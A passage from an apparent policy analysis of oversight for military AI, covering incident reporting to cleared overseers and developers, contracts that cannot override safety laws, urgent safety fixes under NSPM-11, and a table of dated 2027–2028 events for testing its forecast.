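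A legislature could require the agency to report malfunctions and near misses to a cleared overseer, and to give the developer enough technical detail to fix the fault. Agencies would have good reason to worry about such reports, because an enemy who learned that a targeting model fails in snow could plan attacks for snowy weather. Removing places, dates and missions from the developer's copy would help, but sometimes the fault can't be described without revealing the conditions that trigger it. The overseer would then have to decide how much the developer needs to know.

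A safety law should also state that a contract cannot cancel its duties, which would close the gap in SB 53. Agencies would lose some control over what their suppliers disclose, and might have to pay more or accept fewer bidders. NSPM-11's ban on altering military models without approval needs an exception for urgent safety fixes. A developer could propose a fix that takes effect unless the agency objects within, say, 24 hours. The fix could break something else during an operation, so commanders would need the power to postpone it.

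Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into law, including its testing rules and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance (Council on Foreign Relations). Legislation would protect the rules from the next president but make them slower to correct when the technology changes.

### Events that would test the forecast

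| Date | Event | Fits the forecast | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends, with or without a 2027 defence act | Incident reporting stays inside the Pentagon | The act sends reports to developers or the public, or overrides state AI laws |
| 31 January 2027 | A Pentagon committee on advanced AI reports to Congress | It proposes internal safeguards | It proposes independent inspectors |
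| 5 June 2027 | One year since NSPM-11 | The new rules for AI in national security systems exist but are mostly unpublished | Officials have published them in full, or never wrote any |
| 2 August 2027 | EU model duties extend to older models | Developers with defence customers comply | The Commission accepts that a defence contract exempts a commercial model |
| 31 December 2027 | New York's RAISE Act completes its first year | No public sign of an incident report about federal use | A developer reports a failure on a classified network |
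| January 2028 | The Pentagon's deadline for assessing its major AI systems | Congress sees results that the public does not | The Pentagon publishes them, or abandons the assessments |

The New York indicator is the hardest to interpret, because a year without reports could mean that incidents were kept secret or that none happened. If the Pentagon published a yearly count of AI incidents, without naming the locations or systems involved, outsiders could begin to tell the difference.
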